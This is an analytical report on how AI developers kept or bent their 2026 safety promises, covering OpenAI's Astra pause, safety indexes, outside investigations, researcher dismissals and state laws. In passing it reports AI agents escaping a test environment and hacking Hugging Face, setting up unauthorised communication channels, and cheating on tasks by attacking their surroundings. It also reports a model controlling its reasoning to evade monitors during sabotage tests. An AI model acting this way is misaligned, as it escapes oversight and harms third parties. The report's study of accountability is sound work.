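The largest of the five tests began in August 2026 and involved Critical, the top level of OpenAI's framework. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised that it would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework had no such standard, only examples for the High level, but OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical.

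On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical ability in Astra, its next major model. It announced this the following day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its security requirements, for example by isolating test environments and restricting network access. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them and let the rest continue. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

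OpenAI described a broader slowdown on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many smaller pieces of work on Astra. The company estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, a substantial increase for a company short of chips.

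The framework was only one reason for the slowdown. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later said that the two-week pause followed that incident and gave it time to secure its training systems. OpenAI would therefore probably have stopped some of this work even if its framework had not defined a "Critical" level.

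By 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that had not been disclosed. In experts' tests, it also broke through a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

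In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for a release. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the July incident, gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) described as only a handful of partners.

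OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. It was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. It recorded the change and its date at the top of the document, a practice that would help readers of most safety frameworks.

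### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

OpenAI's leaders told reporters that the company had followed its procedure, which was to halt development until it had suitable safeguards. This is true only if "halt" is read loosely, because some training and testing of Astra continued during August under tighter controls.

OpenAI has two reasonable defences. First, it only suspected that Astra was Critical before concluding so around 1 September. For models that OpenAI merely expects to become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards but does not clearly require a halt. Second, the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified the necessary safeguards, which it had begun doing by 7 August.

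The second defence shows how little the promise required. OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard, and the framework did not say anyone else had to approve or even see it. The company described Astra's safeguards in some detail but does not appear to have published a general standard that its next Critical model must meet. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework first, but *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version as the one the company had applied.

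OpenAI gave up several weeks of work on its most important model and told the public why. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) reported that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "Proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Constantin asked whether the caution had come too late, since OpenAI's models had already escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

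Security specialists were divided. In Muncaster's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security firm, noted that the AI companies had spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards without adopting them themselves. He wanted outside oversight. Nick Mo, who runs another security company, objected to the restrictions. He said criminals could already use freely available models with similar abilities and no safeguards, so limiting legitimate customers would only make defence harder. If he is right about those models, OpenAI's caution protected the public less than it seemed to. But his argument is about whether the limit was useful, and a company that agreed with him should have changed it before a model reached it.

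### The framework that OpenAI has not yet replaced

OpenAI also said in its 18 August announcement that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, because it needed an approach that went beyond the existing one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it. This is a good reason to rewrite the framework, since the 2025 version deals mostly with what the company must do before it releases a model, and the July incident happened during testing.

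OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026, but it has published some ideas that might go into one. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The requirement would move the check earlier, when it is more useful. But OpenAI called such safety cases an "aspirational north star", described its rules as initial guidelines, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

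OpenAI published a further account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. This is more than the old framework required, but it is only a description of current practice, and OpenAI could stop without breaking a promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate document written for legal compliance and predates these events.

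For more than three months, outsiders have had only a framework that OpenAI itself considers inadequate. If the company's next model reaches a limit before the new framework appears, OpenAI will be able to follow either the old rules or its more recent guidelines, whichever suits it. It could have prevented this by saying in August that the 2025 text would remain binding until it published a replacement, and that it would follow the stricter rule wherever the old rules and the recent guidelines differed.

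### Who decided, and who could have checked?

| Model | What happened to the promise | What outsiders could see at the time | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | It bound the company, which had just narrowed part of it | The test results and a description of the protections | Whether the security met the standard |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | The company ignored it | The limit and the score | Who approved the release |
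| GPT-5.3-Codex | The company reinterpreted it | The rule and the company's admission | How widely the company used the model internally |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | The company reinterpreted it, or kept it privately | The rule and the jump in performance | The new evaluations and the underlying model |
| GPT-6 Astra | It bound the company in part | The dates of the main pauses and some test results | How much work continued, and what standard ended the halt |

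In all five cases, the developer decided for itself whether it had kept its promise. Outsiders could check only where the company had published both a numerical limit and a result, and only xAI had done so completely. xAI's limit also had the least effect. A clear limit makes a breach easy to see, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop it.

In the two cases where a promise did bind, Anthropic and OpenAI first acted because they could not rule out that their models were dangerous, before they had proof. If they had waited for proof, Anthropic might have released Claude Opus 4 with weaker protections, and OpenAI would have lost most of a month in which to secure Astra. Both companies released their models soon afterwards. These cases show that a promise can make a company spend money on safeguards and accept a delay of some weeks. No company has yet had to choose between breaking its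 promise and giving up a major model altogether.

OpenAI treated uncertainty in opposite ways within six months. In February it could not measure whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and it concluded that a safeguard was unnecessary. It began to pause work in August when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The July incident is the most likely reason for the difference. OpenAI learned from it that its models could escape, and the incident also brought close scrutiny from journalists and governments. Learning and fear of further embarrassment would both have pushed the company towards caution, so we can't tell from the change which mattered more.

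Competition explains the other three cases best, because each company released a product that a strict reading of its rules might have delayed. Fear of exposure explains them less well. xAI published the incriminating score, and OpenAI admitted in its report that it might appear to have fallen short. OpenAI later announced its suspicions about Astra before outsiders could have known of them, though a company can benefit from such an announcement, since a warning that a model is exceptionally good at hacking also advertises it. The missing Google evaluations fit fear of exposure better, because they apparently existed and publishing a summary would have taken very little effort.

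Three of the disputes were about what a rule meant: whether a coding model counted, whether a safeguard depended on autonomy, and whether an updated mode needed new tests. Each company gave its answer only after it had a model to release. A company could instead ask an outside evaluator to explain in writing, when the framework comes out, how the evaluator interprets each rule, and then publish the reply. If OpenAI had done this, it would have learned in 2025 whether other people thought the misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy, and could have corrected the wording or built the safeguards before February.

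## Do AI companies cooperate with outside graders and investigators?

A developer that judges whether it kept its own promises will usually conclude that it did, so the obvious remedy is to have outsiders judge. Graders compare many companies, mostly using what the companies publish, while investigators examine one company from the inside to find out what happened. Both need help that the company is free to refuse, so whether it helps, and on what terms, is evidence about what it wants to keep private.

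### Nine companies and a best grade of C+

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

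The institute also sent every company a 35-question survey on matters that companies often leave out of public documents, including whistleblowing policies, outside testing and the internal use of new models.

| Company | Grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
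| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with a company's position, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. The method creates part of this link, because answering is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer loses the chance to describe good practices it hasn't published. But the theory of unravelling also predicts this pattern, since the companies with the most to show have the most to gain from showing it. Answering alone can't raise a grade very far. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud didn't, and their scores differ by a hundredth of a point.

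Companies have become more willing to take part. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that there was little or no interest at first (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). By the summer of 2025 OpenAI was answering the institute's survey, and its replies in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) named METR and several other organisations that had tested its o3 model before release. Anthropic and xAI also answered questions that year. Tegmark thinks the growing participation "shows that they care". Whether they care about safety or about their grade, an outside grader would have some influence. AI developers seem to be paying attention even though customers put much less pressure on them than applicants put on law schools.

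xAI went the other way. In 2026 it failed to submit a response for the first time since the first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. A survey of this length is a small cost for so rich a company, so a shortage of money can't explain its silence. A shortage of suitable people might, because the index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and a company without one would have little to report and nobody to report it. Fear of exposure fits too, but xAI had published the score that showed its coding model breaking its own honesty limit. Indifference seems more likely.

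### Is the index fair to open models?

Axios gives no reason for the four companies' silence, but it reports an objection from Mistral, the French developer that came last. Mistral releases the weights of its models, so customers can run and alter them. It said that "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add whatever safety controls they need, and that the index penalises this approach. It added that outsiders can inspect open models, and that this is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

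Mistral is right about at least one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safety measures by training it further. A company that releases a model's weights can't prevent this. But that limitation explains only a small part of Mistral's F. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and both received a C- in the area that includes this indicator, where Mistral received an F. Mistral also failed on safety frameworks and governance. A company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblower policy and a safety framework, which Mistral had promised to publish.

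A second complaint is that the institute campaigns on the issue it grades. Axios points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers are well known for their worries about the technology. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A careful company could think such a ban unwise, but it would lose credit for not signing.

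An advocate for regulation also has a reason to mark every company down, so the ranking of the companies is more reliable than their grades. A panel with a different outlook might have given Anthropic a B, but would probably still have ranked it well above xAI. Stelling and colleagues also scored Anthropic higher than OpenAI on governance.

The companies that answered the survey had as much reason to distrust the institute as those that didn't, since it criticises all of them and gave none a grade they would want to advertise. Distrust could still be an honest reason not to answer, but a company that objected only to the grader could publish its answers on its own website.

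### What a score of zero means

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments about AI, and Apple joined the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

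The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company can score zero because it broke its promise or because it kept the promise and said nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Security is also a better excuse for silence here than in most cases, but they argue that companies could probably reveal more without harming their security, finances or reputation. For example, a company could confirm that it limits access to the weights without describing how.

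Some of the zeros are weak evidence about a company's conduct. Several companies barely develop models of their own. Meta was also among the 11, and it was giving away the weights of its main models, so promising to guard them made little sense. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to particular kinds of company. Mistral's complaint about unfair treatment of open developers is a stronger objection to the White House commitments than to the index that prompted it.

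The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, measures disclosure and doesn't claim to measure safety. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a developer can earn a point on one of the index's 100 indicators by disclosing the name of the program it uses to collect web pages and how a website can opt out. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had added new indicators and companies, so not all of the drop came from previously graded companies disclosing less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

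IBM's result shows that openness is not a measure of safety. IBM came far ahead of every leading developer on transparency, although it had not published a full safety framework. Its models are also well behind the most capable ones, so it has fewer dangerous results to disclose.

### How publishing more can make a company look worse

People who follow AI hear mostly about failures, and only about those that someone reveals. Take two invented developers, Alder and Birch. Alder is safer, but it searches hard for failures and publishes most of what it finds. Birch publishes only the failures it can't hide.

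| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Share that the company publishes | 80% | 10% |
| Failures that the public sees | 8 | 2 |

Alder has ten failures and publishes eight, while Birch has twenty and publishes two. Alder therefore appears to have four times as many failures as Birch, although it has half as many. To match Birch's public record while still publishing 80% of its failures, Alder would have to cut them from ten to two or three. It could match Birch immediately by publishing only a fifth of the ten. Alder's leaders might do this even if they didn't fear an accurate record, because the public would be comparing their accurate record with Birch's inaccurate one.

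Scorecards based on disclosure create the opposite bias. Wang and colleagues would give Alder points for its reports and Birch none, even if Birch had excellent safeguards it never described. The Future of Life Institute's index has both biases, since one indicator covers publicly reported safety incidents and a whole area rewards sharing information. Anthropic's best mark, a B+, was for sharing information, so publishing more probably helps a company's overall grade. The institute admits that it has trouble telling a company that discloses little from one that does little, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

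It doesn't rely entirely on the companies' own accounts, though. It considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but judged that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from disparaging the company. A grader could reduce the bias further by asking how hard each company looks for failures, and by counting failures per thousand tests instead of per year. But someone would have to investigate inside Birch to learn whether it was hiding anything.

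### OpenAI lets investigators in

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings of its investigation, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited METR to carry out an independent assessment and publish the results.

METR sent two of its own staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. When they questioned how OpenAI had chosen the records it gave them, the company invited them back for two more days, and then for another two after they pointed out that the records were incomplete. They began with about 285 transcripts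 of the agents' actions and reasoning, and ended with about 1,300. They also spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

OpenAI's cooperation is strong evidence against a simple version of the theory that AI leaders fear being made to look bad. The incident was among the most embarrassing in the company's history, yet OpenAI gave outsiders more material whenever they said they needed it. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

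OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than a hundred. It commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. That statement is valuable because readers who can't judge the missing material themselves can still decide whether to trust the investigators who saw it.

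The three investigators also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of the material, because there were too many long transcripts for them to read. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them about what the agents did.

### The questions METR was not there to answer

METR's report addresses seven questions, all about the agents, such as whether they had worked together and tried to hide what they were doing. It does not evaluate OpenAI's judgement. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, some earlier incidents during training, and a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

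At least one finding still raises a question about OpenAI's judgement. Several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised ways of communicating since at least May, about two months before the attack. Investigators examining the company would have asked when its managers learned this, who decided to continue the tests, and whether anybody objected. Wijk and colleagues could report only what the researchers had told them.

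In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI didn't answer these questions in its own report either. He credits OpenAI with some good practical steps but complains of "a distinct lack of self-reflection", particularly about its decisions and safety culture.

OpenAI shared a lot about its models but much less about the people in charge of them. A leader who feared personal blame would do roughly the same, but a lawyer might also advise it, because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and a written finding that managers had ignored a warning could be expensive in court. Time was also short. The agents' behaviour was the most urgent thing to understand, and OpenAI's own investigation was still going on. OpenAI could show that time was the reason by letting someone review its decisions now that the emergency is over.

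The investigators were unusually frank about another limit on their independence. METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and they wrote that they were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. This concern affected some of their choices in drafting and editing the report, though they stand by its conclusions. Holden Karnofsky has a similar worry about safety frameworks, that companies will stop making themselves accountable if honesty brings only criticism. An invited investigator is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter, such as a hospital inspector, who can return even after a harsh report.

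A reader made a similar point in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The reader criticised OpenAI, not METR, for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies will not offer it.

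Other companies have accepted some private scrutiny. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined participating companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company received a private report and then approved what METR could reveal. This is close to the test for strategic ignorance described earlier, and the companies passed it because they were willing to learn what METR would find, even though they kept a veto over what the public learned.

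### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety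 team members* that OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online. Their accounts differ from one another.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him in conversation, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along, and that he tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

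Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruitment, asked the IT department to end it when she no longer needed it, and was still waiting when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. She said she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

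All three deny leaking information to *The Information*, which published an article in September about whether OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their work.

Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated OpenAI for METR. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

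The messages help OpenAI's case somewhat. A company that lets investigators see its secrets needs to know what its staff have told them, and it can't find out if the messages have been automatically deleted. People who want AI companies to keep records should also be uncomfortable with the deletion. But investigators often learn most from informal conversations, and employees who must write every remark on a system their employer can read will be more careful about what they say.

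Nobody outside OpenAI knows why it dismissed them. The company has not said what information they mishandled, who received it, which written policy they broke, or whether that policy existed at the time. It has also not said whether it treated other employees who did the same things more leniently. The researchers can describe only what OpenAI told them, and they have an obvious interest in giving the most favourable version. Korbak and Wang report such different reasons that their contact with METR is less likely to explain everything, but a company that wanted to remove several critics could also naturally find a separate fault with each.

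OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing any secrets by giving an independent person the policies, with their dates, and the evidence against each researcher, then publishing that person's opinion on whether the dismissals followed the rules. Until it does, the dismissals are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives but better evidence about what its remaining staff will do. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, employees can only guess what is allowed. Cautious employees who have to guess will tell outside evaluators less, whatever OpenAI intended.

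### Employee-like access

The dismissals came just after OpenAI had promised evaluators much more access. On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. A competitor's example seems to have mattered here, as it does with safeguards that depend on what rivals do, but this time it encouraged more openness.

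Researchers soon suggested specific terms for such a promise. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, recommended that evaluators work inside a company continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate concerns. At about the same time, OpenAI listed four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles it wanted them to follow. One principle would give the company time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

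The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and choose its own priorities within it. METR also plans to retest the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor its models, having found weaknesses in an earlier version over the summer. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is more like a contractor's than an inspector's.

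The other two organisations have published their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce takes no payment, will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee.

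Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

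Critics focused on the limits on evaluators' conversations with employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

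In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He is right on both points. By GovAI's standard, OpenAI has provided a way to escalate concerns, at least for Transluce, but has not yet provided continuous access. A first trial is bound to be limited, and letting outsiders read every internal message would be a real security risk. But Altman set no deadline for his commitment and did not define "employee-like", so OpenAI can say it is still working to meet it.

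Under the agreements, Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, which earlier arrangements did not include. Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027. If OpenAI has mostly declined requests that touch on secret methods, security will be the best explanation for its limits, but fear of exposure will look much more likely if it has allowed those requests and declined ones about who knew what and when.

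## What changes when the law demands a record?

OpenAI entered these agreements by choice and helped set their terms. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have taken away some of that choice by requiring the largest developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. These laws make it harder for a company to keep no record, but they also give it a new reason to record very little.

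### Two state laws and a European code

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and the protection of model weights, but the company decides how strict to be. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them.

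New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 because of changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed it in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most capable models one way to meet their duties under the Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends its framework, and a report on each model, to the European Commission's AI Office. It has to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

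| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

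Gallagher argues that California's maximum penalty of $1 million does little to deter companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, so it took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A European fine of 3% of that revenue would be about $600 million.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, and the office does not appear to have brought a public case. Even so, under SB 53 a court could decide what the framework meant, though probably long after the release. Nobody outside OpenAI had that authority before 2026.

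### Attempts to override the states

A federal law could remove these duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Gallagher points out that the White House's recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

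At the end of September, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse over a replacement. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force and that consensus was "elusive". SB 53 therefore still applied. If Congress did override it, the companies' next steps would help show why they had published their compliance documents, since a developer that did so only because of the law would have no reason to continue.

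### Why a lawyer would advise promising less

While safety promises are voluntary, a company may find it worthwhile for its reputation to promise to stop training when a test score passes 50%. Once the company can be penalised for failing to comply, its lawyers have good reason to prefer a promise to "consider appropriate measures", which is much harder to break.

A company's legal risk depends on how many promises it makes as well as how they are worded. If a framework contains ten specific promises and the company has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, independently of the others, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one. Cutting the ten to three reduces this to about 14%. The public then has seven fewer promises to check, even if the company behaves as it did before. Companies have an incentive to make fewer promises even when the fine is small, because an official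 finding that a company broke a safety law could also frighten customers and help other people sue.

Anthropic's two documents are the clearest example. When SB 53 took effect, the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the pause commitment and specific safeguards for models that crossed a threshold. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for the law, also sorts dangers into tiers, but Gallagher found that it attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises were therefore in the document California could not enforce. The compliance framework was broader in one respect, since it included tiers for cyberattacks, which the voluntary policy had only promised to keep investigating.

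The Midas Project objected strongly, partly because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 as a way to make every company explain how it handles risk. Gallagher writes that if the most safety-conscious developer treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments", the others will do the same. Anthropic does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. When it published the compliance framework, it said its voluntary policy would continue to describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

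This is a reasonable purpose for a second document, and a company may be more willing to try an ambitious safeguard if failure isn't a legal violation. The law also still partly covers the voluntary policy, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But Anthropic chose to leave the pause out of its compliance framework, when it could have included its firmest promises and left out only the experimental ones.

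However, filing the voluntary policy under SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause commitment. The law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification, and Anthropic published a long justification in February 2026. Keeping the policy in a separate document protected Anthropic against a charge of breaking the commitment while it was in force, but the company didn't need that protection to drop the commitment.

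Legal risk explains the difference between the two documents better than fear of exposure does. A company whose leaders mainly feared a record of their mistakes would have had little reason to support a law that required such a record from everybody. It would also probably have made its voluntary policy as vague as the legally required one. Competition could also explain Anthropic's support for SB 53, since the law put some of the same burden on its rivals.

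### What a lawsuit can bring out

Companies also have to think about documents they never meant to publish. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, including emails, chat messages, drafts and private forecast logs, through a process called discovery. A company can withhold only what the law specifically protects, although a judge can refuse demands that are disproportionate to the case.

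A written estimate of risk can be used against the person who wrote it, even when the estimate is good. An executive might log twenty possible accidents and give each a 5% chance. If the estimates are right, about one of them should happen. A lawyer for the victims would then show the jury that the company knew of the danger, estimated its probability and released the model anyway. The jury might hear little about the other nineteen, or about the companies that never made an estimate.

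Some experimental evidence supports the fear. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Doing the analysis did not protect the company from punitive damages, and companies that placed a higher value on each life tended to face larger awards. A company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to discuss such tradeoffs aloud than to write them down.

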